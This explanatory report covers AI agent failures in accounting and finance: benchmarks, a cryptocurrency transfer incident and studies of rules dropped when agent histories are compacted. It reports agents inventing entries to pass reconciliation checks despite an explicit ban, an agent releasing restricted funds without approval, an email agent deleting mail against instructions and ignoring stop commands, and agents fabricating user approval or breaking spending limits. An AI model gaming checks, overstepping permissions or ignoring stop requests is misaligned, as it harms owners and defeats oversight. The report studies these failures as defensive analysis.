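| Profit | $1,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | −$5,000 |
| Debt to the client at month end | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bank balance at month end | $27,000 | $27,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |

The firm made $1,000 in each month, but its books show a large profit in January and a heavy loss in February. The bank balance is right in both months, so the reconciliation passes. In January, the owner might pay a bonus that the firm can't afford. An agent that uses earlier months as a guide may also repeat the mistake the next time a client pays in advance.

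### AccountingBench

Penrose asked models to close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, month by month, and compared the results with a human accountant's. The data covered a year and came from the company's payment, card, payroll and bank providers. Members of the Penrose team described the set-up in a Hacker News discussion. The models could query the data, run Python code and build their own tools. The ledger already held eight months of past transactions, so the models could look up how the company had treated similar items. The harness cleared the context window every month, but the models could retrieve their earlier decisions and comments.

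After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Penrose's findings as quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. A Penrose announcement copied by frontpage names Claude 4 and Grok 4 as the models that started well. Lee's *AI In Accounting*, a summary for an accounting firm's clients, reports that other models could not close even one month. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted only the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse than the chart suggests.

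The first month was easier because the opening balances were correct and the past records offered clear precedents. In later months the models started from balances they had got wrong themselves. In one case, a bank account's opening balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models tended to respond by doing nothing or by making a single pass through the data without removing duplicates, which added more errors.

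Clearing the context window each month could not stop this, because the errors were in the ledger. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, they were only in the model's history. Checking the system of record does not help when the agent has filled it with mistakes. Penrose's team said context length was not the only cause of the failures.

Some errors were misclassifications. Claude recorded a web hosting bill as a software subscription, although hosting is part of the direct cost of this company's product. The error leaves total spending unchanged but makes the product look more profitable than it is. Lee reports that the models also tended to slip from accrual accounting into recording income and costs when cash moved, which is the mistake in the design firm's books.

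Classifying transactions is difficult even when the task is short. Public Accountant describes a test by Digits, a company that sells accounting software, on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None of the 19 general-purpose models classified more than 70% correctly. Digits reported a better score for its own product, which blocks any category outside the client's list of accounts. This prevents invented categories, but an agent can still pick the wrong one from the list.

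### Entries that make the numbers add up

The models passed reconciliation checks while their books were going wrong. Penrose found that they sometimes did this by inventing transactions or adding real ones unrelated to the gap. One agent, stuck on a problem with plus and minus signs, decided to look for a past transaction of the right size to cover the difference. Penrose had explicitly forbidden this, and said the ban reduced the behavior at first but the models eventually ignored it.

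A false entry that makes the books balance hides the original error. Suppose the design firm's ledger shows $27,000 and the bank statement shows $26,300 because the agent failed to record a $700 insurance payment. The agent cannot find the cause, so it enters $700 of office supplies that nobody bought, and the reconciliation passes. The books now contain two errors instead of one, and the gap that would have led someone to look for the first is gone. If the insurance invoice turns up in February and the agent records it as well, the ledger will be $700 too low, and the agent will have a new gap to fill. If the $700 had instead been stolen, the firm might never find out.

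The check fails because it compares a single total, and many different sets of entries add up to the same total. The agent can also write to one of the two records being compared. A stricter check would match every entry to a line on the bank statement, which the agent can't alter. Even that would show only that $700 left the account, and someone would still need an invoice to show what the money paid for.

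Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that human bookkeepers also often create entries to force a balance, known as plug entries. An owner can at least ask a bookkeeper how an entry got there and expect an explanation, whereas a model asked about something it has made up may invent further details, as the Andon Labs agents did.

A Penrose team member described the errors as "more reward hacking vs pure hallucinations", where reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing the task behind it. The two overlap, because a purchase invented to pass a check is still a hallucination, though a real transaction used to fill an unrelated gap is not. In both cases the agent may have had all the records it needed, so more information would not necessarily have helped.

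### APEX-Accounting

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp, which sells corporate cards and finance software. Its 160 tasks are set in ten simulated companies, each frozen at the end of a month. Accountants with a median of 11 years' experience wrote and solved the tasks. In the largest group, with 61 tasks, the agent must reconcile two sources and explain the differences. Another 45 concern schedules and accruals, such as spreading a cost over the months it covers. The rest involve entering transactions or explaining why results differ from a budget or an earlier period.

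Each request is short and usually does not name the relevant files. The agent has to find them, 7.5 on average, and can use accounting software, spreadsheets, email and code. The accountants also wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 13.7 criteria that an answer either meets or does not. One criterion requires the answer to state that certain legal fees total $23,500. An AI judge applied the rubrics to the final answers. It agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of a test sample of 1,687 criteria.

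Nine models tried every task eight times. An answer counts as a full solution only if it meets every criterion.

| Model | Criteria met | Solved on a single try | Solved at least once in eight tries | Solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
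| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The columns differ so much because the first gives partial credit and the others count only attempts that meet every criterion. A model that met 13 of 14 criteria on every attempt at a task would score 93% in the first column and zero in the others. A model with a 50% chance of meeting every criterion on each attempt would almost certainly solve the task at least once in eight tries, but would have only a 0.4% chance of solving it all eight times.

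The table also shows that each model's successes were concentrated on certain tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 9.5% of tasks on a single try, 20.1% at least once in eight tries, and 1.9% on all eight. If all tasks had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have solved about 55% at least once and practically none every time. More attempts therefore help less than the single-try rate suggests. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever produced a full solution.

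For unattended work that recurs every month, the most relevant measure is the share of tasks a model gets right in all eight attempts, because nobody will be there to discard the bad ones. The share it solves at least once is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer, which in accounting can take nearly as long as doing the work. For one irreversible payment, the single-attempt success rate is the closest guide. A single success is weak evidence that a model will solve the same task every time. Only about three in ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's fully correct answers came from tasks it solved in all eight attempts.

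The share of criteria met is more informative when an accountant will review the draft. Supervised use can work well. Public Accountant cites a Stanford and MIT study in which accountants with AI bookkeeping tools finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality.

The 2.6% represents about four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.2%, so it does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is more consistent than Claude Fable 5. The tasks are also unusually hard. Frontier models did consistently well on the original pool of 599, so Mercor kept the simulated companies where those models scored lowest. An agent doing routine bookkeeping should succeed more often.

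Newer models have improved on the first measure, the share of criteria met. Gemini 4 Argon leads the current table on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page with 71.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with July's, because the benchmark now has 100 tasks and the scores average four tries. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books, because the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

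### Consistency on easy questions

Consistency is a problem even when the questions are easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average success rate fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each (16 correct answers).

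Repetition alone accounts for little of that fall. Given the same question four times, the top five models were right every time on 94% to 98% of questions. Most of the drop comes from also requiring correct answers to the three variants of each question, mainly because small error rates compound. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering one question correctly four times in a row. If its results on the four versions were independent, its chance of doing so on all of them would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The measured figure was 80.5%, so a small error rate is enough to explain the result without any special weakness on reworded questions. The far lower scores on APEX-Accounting reflect harder and longer tasks as well as the demand for consistency.

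Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded attempts. The other half came from questions it got right only some of the time. Running an agent twice and comparing the answers can expose an intermittent error, but the answers will agree if the agent makes the same mistake both times.

The exam is only loosely related to bookkeeping. Models answer in a single reply without tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But reading text in images was one of the models' weaker skills, which matters for bookkeeping because many invoices arrive as scans. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models did on a single try, although Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the same person would be right every time. Companies have someone else review the books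 partly because accountants make mistakes too.

### What went wrong in the failed tasks

Benchek and colleagues had an AI judge assign a main cause to each of 74 low-scoring APEX-Accounting runs by the three best models, because a low score alone does not show whether an agent made something up, missed a document or reasoned badly. The judge attributed 53 runs to reasoning failures, ten to not finding the right information, eight to not following instructions and three to poor planning.

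The category closest to invented facts covers information that an agent attributes to a source that does not contain it. The judge chose this category as the main cause in none of the 74 runs. However, the categories overlap. In one case counted as a reasoning failure, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The permission did not exist, so the error could also count as a hallucination. It is also a governance failure, because the agent released the money without approval from the person entitled to give it.

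In seven of the reasoning failures, the agent worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. This resembles the lost rules and missing facts seen in long tasks, but the judge's labels do not show whether the result had left the context window.

A sample task from a simulated law firm shows how several faults can combine. The agent, running on Muse Spark 1.1, had to reconcile the firm's record of costs it had paid on behalf of clients with the general ledger. Both showed a balance of zero, but both left out $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers, which the firm had recorded as its own expense instead of as money to recover from a client. The agent found the bills but did not open the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees. It then took the zero balance as a sign that nothing was missing. Its final answer corrected the labels on three small items totalling $2,950,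 recommended no change to the ledger, and met 11 of the 24 criteria.

Unlike in AccountingBench, nobody had forced these figures to match, but the matching totals hid the error in the same way. A person who saw only the agent's conclusion would have read that the accounts agreed.

Better software around the model made little difference. Benchek and colleagues tested a second harness, based on one that Ramp uses, which blocks repeated identical tool calls and lets the agent delegate reading to sub-agents. It raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok 4.5 improved clearly. A larger budget helped some models greatly. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50, but Muse Spark 1.1 gained less than five percentage points over the same range. Mercor concludes in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built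 with Ramp* that better retrieval alone will not solve the problem, since most failures by the leading models came after they had found the right information.

### Accuracy and risk

Zichen Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Standard Benchmarks Fail* that finance benchmarks focus on how well agents perform and neglect the risks of using them, including hallucination, outdated information and manipulation by attackers. They say a good average score can hide the failures that would do the most damage.

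APEX-Accounting is more demanding than the usual accuracy test because it measures consistency, but the criticism still applies to its main score. All criteria have equal weight, so missing a $23,500 error can lower an agent's score by the same amount as missing a small one. The simulation also can't distinguish a mistake that could be corrected the next morning from one that would lead to an irreversible payment.

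The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent would stop and ask when an invoice is unreadable or an approval is missing, though doing so would prevent many bad payments. Before choosing the final tasks, Mercor removed 24 in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information, because there were too few to make a useful group and they would have needed a person to answer the agent's questions.

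## The agent that gave away its whole token balance

On February 22, 2026, an LLM agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $320 in cryptocurrency but sent all 52.4 million tokens it held of that currency. Unlike the mistakes in APEX-Accounting's simulated companies, this one moved real money. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, published a detailed account of how the agent lost track of what it owned.

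### From the crash to the transfer

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents. He writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, on his blog pashpashpash, that he gave it a wallet with $50,000, a social media account and tools for trading tokens. The money was in SOL, the currency of Solana, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told the agent to turn the $50,000 into $1 million and to make no mistakes.

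Strangers soon created a memecoin, a token whose price depends mostly on online attention, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent 5% of all the tokens. When people on X begged the agent for money, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post a mocking comment.

Pash describes the failure as follows:

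1. A tool call with a name longer than 200 characters got into the agent's history. The model's provider rejects any request that contains such a name, and the harness sends the history with every request, so every request failed. The agent had been inactive for more than six hours when Pash noticed.
2. Pash tried to compact the history, but compaction needs a working model call and failed with the same error. He then started a new session with an empty history.
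3. He told the agent to read its old conversations and bring itself up to date. Within minutes it was behaving as it had before the crash.
4. A user asked for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR to give him.
5. It checked its balance after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, assumed that it had just bought them all, and sent them.

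Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, gives the exact amount as 52,439,283 tokens. Nobody could reverse the transfer, and the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes.

### Three layers of memory

OpenClaw stores what an agent knows in three layers, and the crash affected them differently.

| Layer | What it holds | After the new session began |
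|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, tool calls and their results | Outside the context window, though a transcript remained on disk |
| Workspace files | Notes on the agent's personality, tools and knowledge, which the harness loads at the start of each session | Intact |
| Search index | The same notes, in a form the agent can search by meaning | Intact, but limited to what the notes contained |

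The agent had never written the 5% allocation in its notes. Pash says it didn't seem like the kind of thing to write down. The agent had learned about the allocation by using the wallet, so the agent's only record of it was in the conversation.

OpenClaw's safeguard for such facts is the memory flush. When a conversation gets long, the harness adds a hidden turn that prompts the model to save anything important to a file before compaction. In an example from OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush*, a model with a context window of 32,768 tokens starts flushing at 20,576 tokens and has to compact at 24,576.

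The flush never ran because the session crashed before it reached compaction. A flush after the crash would have failed too, since the model has to write the notes and the provider was rejecting every request. The flush could have helped only if it had run before the malformed tool call entered the history. Even then, the model might have left the allocation out of its notes.

Another possible safeguard was an optional OpenClaw feature that saves recent messages to a file when the owner starts a new session. By default it saves 15, according to OpenClaw's *Session Memory Hook*. The feature existed before the incident, but Pash does not say whether he had turned it on. The last 15 messages would probably not have included the allocation, which the agent had received days earlier.

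Pash believed that a recent update had already fixed the crash and that he was running an older version. That fits a release dated the next day, in which OpenClaw (2026) stopped malformed tool names from making sessions unusable. The new code discards any tool call with a name longer than 64 characters, before saving the history and when reloading it. This should prevent the same crash, but an agent can still lose unsaved facts if its session fails for another reason. SynapseAI's database of agent errors lists a similar bug, in which malformed tool identifiers left sessions that nobody could load or compact.

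### Habits without the state of the wallet

After the crash, the agent recovered its habits from old conversations in which it had bought tokens, sent them to people who begged and posted about it. It repeated this routine but did not work out what was in the wallet before its next purchase. The routine had been safe before the crash because the agent knew that most of its LOBSTAR came from the allocation and could tell a new purchase from the rest. It no longer had that knowledge when it resumed the routine.

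Pash's own account suggests that this knowledge survived the crash, although he writes that it existed in the crashed session "and nowhere else". OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the full conversation stays on disk, and the agent read the old transcripts after the restart. If the allocation had come up in the conversation, it was probably still in those files. The blockchain also had a permanent record of the tokens arriving. So the fact was missing from the context window but still recorded elsewhere, and the agent either didn't find it or didn't use it. Pash had asked it to catch up on its conversations and had not told it to review the wallet.

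A missing fact, one of the four causes of a wrong payment, led to this one. The agent read its balance from the system of record just before paying, and the balance was correct and up to date. That check would have caught an outdated balance, but it could not show where the tokens had come from. The agent wrongly inferred that it had just bought all of them. That inference was also a hallucination, but the agent would have had no reason to make it if it had known where the tokens came from.

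The agent made the error because it didn't remember the allocation, but it could still have caught it by checking whether the purchase was plausible. If $320 had bought 52.4 million tokens, each would have cost about $0.000006, roughly a thousandth of the market price.

### The decimal theory

Before Pash published his explanation, an X user called Branch proposed a different one. In a post quoted by HodlFM (2026), Branch argued that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 1,000 times as many because it got the decimals wrong.

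Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit. LOBSTAR has six decimals, so the blockchain records one token as 1,000,000 units. If software treated it as having nine decimals, it would convert 52,439.283 tokens into 52,439,283,000,000 units. The blockchain would read that number as

52,439,283,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 52,439,283 tokens

which is the amount the agent sent. A mix-up between six and nine decimals therefore gives the right factor. Confusing units with whole tokens, the version in Le (2026), *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, would not, because it would produce an error of a factor of a million.

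The main problem with the decimal theory is that the transfer emptied the agent's LOBSTAR holding. Le reports that blockchain records show the full balance leaving in one transfer, and the agent posted that it had sent "my entire holdings". A thousandfold error would do this only if the intended gift was exactly a thousandth of the balance, or if the wallet software reduced an oversized request to the amount available. Pash's explanation requires neither, since an agent that mistakes its balance for its purchase will send the whole balance.

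The factor of 1,000 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The tokens were worth between $250,000 and $450,000 on paper, about 800 to 1,400 times the $320 the user asked for, so sending the whole balance would have looked like a thousandfold error whatever the cause. Branch's figure of 52,439 matches the first five digits of the amount sent, so it may come from dividing that amount by 1,000.

Chloe lists the decimal error and the loss of wallet state as separate failures. Either alone could account for the amount, or they could have combined. If the agent misread its balance as 52,439.283 tokens, that would have looked like a reasonable amount for $320, which would explain why the price didn't seem wrong. Pash does not describe such a misreading.

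CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that the agent blamed its poor arithmetic. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because models can invent explanations for their mistakes, and this agent also posted that it had been trying to send four dollars, when the request was for 4 SOL.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the agent misinterpreted the request. That doesn't fit Pash's account, in which the agent bought about the right amount and made its mistake afterwards. The agent also doesn't seem to have been persuaded by the story about the uncle. It replied, "If he died tomorrow I would laugh. Please send updates," and it was already in the habit of giving tokens to people who begged.

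### What remains unsettled

The blockchain shows when tokens moved and how many, but not why the agent chose the amount. Finding that out would require the session log, including what the balance check returned and what the model wrote before the transfer. The blockchain could still help test Pash's account. He describes a purchase of about $300 just before the transfer, which the decimal theory does not require, and that purchase should be in the public record if it happened.

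Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Pash, who gave the most detailed account of the incident, benefited from it because the attention increased trading in LOBSTAR and the fees went to his agent's wallet. TokenPost reports that the recipient moved the proceeds to another address that already held a lot of money, which added to the suspicion. That doesn't connect the recipient to Pash, and HodlFM found no public confirmation that anyone had staged the transfer.

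### How much the mistake cost

Reported values for the tokens range from $250,000 to $450,000. Pash gives $450,000 in his title, and SolanaFloor gives about $441,000. The agent's own post gave a quarter of a million dollars, and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, also reports roughly $250,000. All of these are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a market price. LOBSTAR's price was moving quickly, which may explain much of the disagreement.

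The recipient got only about $40,000, or 9% of the $441,000. CryptoRank puts the token's liquidity, meaning the assets available for trading against it, at about $300,000 at the time. The gift was worth more on paper than the entire pool it had to be sold into, so each sale pushed the price down for the next one. HodlFM reported that LOBSTAR's total market value fell to around $600,000 during the sale, when 5% of the supply was worth $30,000 on paper. The total market value then recovered to more than $8 million.

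The agent could not have quickly sold its tokens for $441,000 either, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what they would have fetched that day. Neither figure represents money Pash had put in, because strangers had given the agent nearly all of the tokens. The agent also came out ahead. Pash writes that fees from people trading on the news had brought its wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the day. A company that sent its reserves to the wrong supplier could not expect similar income to offset the loss.

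### What would have prevented it

The simplest precaution would have been to check the balance before the purchase as well as after it. At about $0.0084 per token, the price implied by the $441,000 valuation, $320 would have bought roughly 38,000 tokens. If the balance had risen from 52,401,283 to 52,439,283, the agent could have subtracted the first figure from the second and sent 38,000 without needing to remember the allocation. This method can still fail if other tokens arrive between the two checks, which is a real possibility for a wallet that receives gifts from strangers.

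Taking the amount from the purchase receipt avoids that problem, because the receipt shows how many tokens the buyer received, regardless of what else is in the wallet. The harness could pass this number directly to the transfer tool, so the model wouldn't have to work out the amount from a balance.

Saving the state of the wallet to a file would have addressed the memory loss, but the agent would have had to do this when it received the allocation, since it had no chance to save anything after the crash. According to OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), the harness keeps daily notes but loads only those from today and yesterday when a session starts, so a note from the day of the allocation might not have appeared. A lasting fact such as "strangers gave this wallet 5% of all LOBSTAR" belonged in the agent's long-term notes. A saved balance would soon have been out of date, but this note would still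 have explained the 52 million. Chloe suggests requiring a wallet check whenever a session restarts, which would also have shown the agent a large balance before it bought anything.

If the decimal theory is right, these precautions might not have been enough. An agent could work out correctly that it had bought 38,000 tokens and still send 38 million because the transfer tool converted the number wrongly. The harness would have to compare the final transfer with the intended gift, in the same units, before sending it to catch this error. A limit on transfer size, enforced outside the model, could have blocked the payment under either explanation.

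## Rules lost when an agent's history is summarised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her personal email. The agent was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and had told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting mail without waiting.

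In her screenshot, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 PM what it is doing, then writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent keeps running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" that would trash all mail from before February 15 not on its list to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated database entry, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

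Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness summarises the agent's history. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but that inbox never triggered compaction, so it could not have exposed the problem. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and she wrote that the agent lost the instruction at that point. Her diagnosis fits the difference between the two inboxes, but confirming it would require the summary itself, because a model can also ignore a rule that is still in its context window. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

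Compaction does not explain why the agent ignored her messages, which she sent after the deletions had begun. A chat message can affect an agent only once the harness passes it to the model, and the screenshot does not show whether that happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design rules, makes the harness responsible for stopping the agent. After a stop, the harness must not start a new tool call or send the model a new request. Joshi's own harness failed this rule when he checked it against the list.

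### A controlled repeat

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, set up a similar situation to measure how often it goes wrong. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions but not act until told. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A script then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

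| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the rule repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unauthorised deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the rule out (37%). Losing the rule made a violation much more likely but far from certain. In one session the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

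The effective sample is smaller than 100 sessions because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each one with five different phrases. The 25 sessions that kept the rule came from five summaries. The zero before compaction also came from 20 runs.

For the last column, the script repeated the rule in its first message after compaction. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. A reminder can therefore restore a lost rule without preventing the model from making up the permission that the rule requires.

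### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as an instruction that governs how an agent does its work but isn't the goal of that work. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf, and inserted them one at a time near the start of long histories. They then checked whether each constraint was still there after the history was summarised. On average, 17% of the constraints remained in the summaries.

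| Model that wrote the summary | Prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic's | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic's | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

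The 17% is a plain average over these results and those of two cruder methods, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes less informative words. Both cruder methods kept almost none of the rules, and without them the average is about 23%. Neither average predicts how many rules a particular agent will keep, because the same model with the same prompt kept 98% in one setting and 7% in another.

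The chat setting was also artificial, because each history joined about 128 separate conversations and the inserted rule usually had nothing to do with them. To test more natural rules, the researchers took 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, along with the records of the agents that had worked on those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Summaries were more likely to keep rules that appeared later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, summaries of the tool-use histories kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. A spending limit that an owner states only on the first day is therefore more likely to be lost than one stated later.

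### Spending limits and other company rules

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested rules closer to those a finance department would set, such as a $100 cap on purchases. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, filled its history with harmless work and then asked for something the rule forbade. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the result did not depend on another model's judgement.

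Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, did every task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, they broke one in 30% of episodes. They broke the purchase limit in nine of 21 episodes (43%). When Chen gave the models no rules, they took the actions the rules would have forbidden 47% of the time, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rules' effect.

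Only 189 of the 1,323 episodes tested ordinary compaction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke rules in 59% of episodes after compaction, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none.

Violations rose by an average of 50 points for company rules, such as the purchase limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the safety norms in training and can follow them without a reminder, but they can't learn one company's $100 limit that way.

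Chen also found that agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. These episodes cover five of the models and include some in which Chen had added bulky or hostile text to the history. A recheck of 81 compaction episodes gave similar results, with violations in none of the 18 where the summary kept the rule and in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

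That comparison alone does not prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because rules might survive more often in easier episodes. A smaller test on GLM-5.1 gives stronger evidence. The model never broke a company rule when the rule appeared in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

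### Which model writes the summary

One model can write the summary while another continues the work. Chen tested every pairing of three models on the five company-rule tasks, with 15 episodes per pairing.

| Summary written by | Violations with DeepSeek as the agent | With GLM as the agent | With Claude as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

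GLM looked safe in the main test because its own summaries preserved the rules. When it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rules about half the time. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not. The summariser's role is well supported, but dismissing the agent's goes too far, because violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. A careful model in charge of payments therefore gives its owner less protection if a cheaper model summarises its history.

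The harness can also change the result. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs with the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available memory library, although it had broken none in Chen's own harness.

### Why summaries leave rules out

A summary is meant to let the agent carry on with its task. Anthropic's prompt, for example, lists the current state, next steps and lessons learned as things to include. An agent paying invoices needs a record of which ones are still open, but it can go on paying them without the rule that large ones need approval. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models drop rules first because they can continue the task without them, though they may not continue correctly. This is a hypothesis, but it matches the kinds of instruction that go missing.

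Prompts that fail to ask for rules can explain at most part of the loss, since several common prompts already ask for them. OpenClaw's has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences", and the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which *Persistent Context Graphs* reprints, asks for both. Wang and colleagues added a stronger request to Anthropic's prompt, telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. In the chat setting, most rules were still lost, although the share that survived rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

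Rules are lost partly because summaries have limited space. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt wrote about 530 tokens to summarise a history of 10,000 tokens and only about 630 to summarise one of 100,000. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of surviving rules fell from 88% to 23% and violations rose from 7% to 28%. His main test used a tight limit, so a harness that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules on histories of the same length.

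Repeated compaction adds to the loss because each summary draws on the last one, so a rule that has been dropped cannot be recovered from the agent's context. In Chen's test, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. A person might notice a gap in their notes and look up the missing part, but *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent is unlikely to search if it cannot tell that anything is missing.

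### What agents can reread

Compaction does less damage to the work itself. In an October 2026 study, Salle and colleagues gave frontier models long jobs, such as reproducing a research paper's code or rebuilding a program from scratch, and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

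The scores held up because the agents kept their work in files. After each compaction, they could open the code and see how far they had got. A bookkeeping agent can likewise find unpaid invoices in the ledger, but it cannot recover an approval limit that its manager mentioned only in a chat.

The program-rebuilding task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appeared once, in the first message. On average, about one of the three was missing from the summary after the first compaction, two after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

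The cheating in the study began before the first compaction, so these losses did not explain it. An agent already breaking a rule may also be less likely to write that rule into its summary. The experiment shows that summaries drop rules, but it gives no evidence that losing them changed how the agents behaved.

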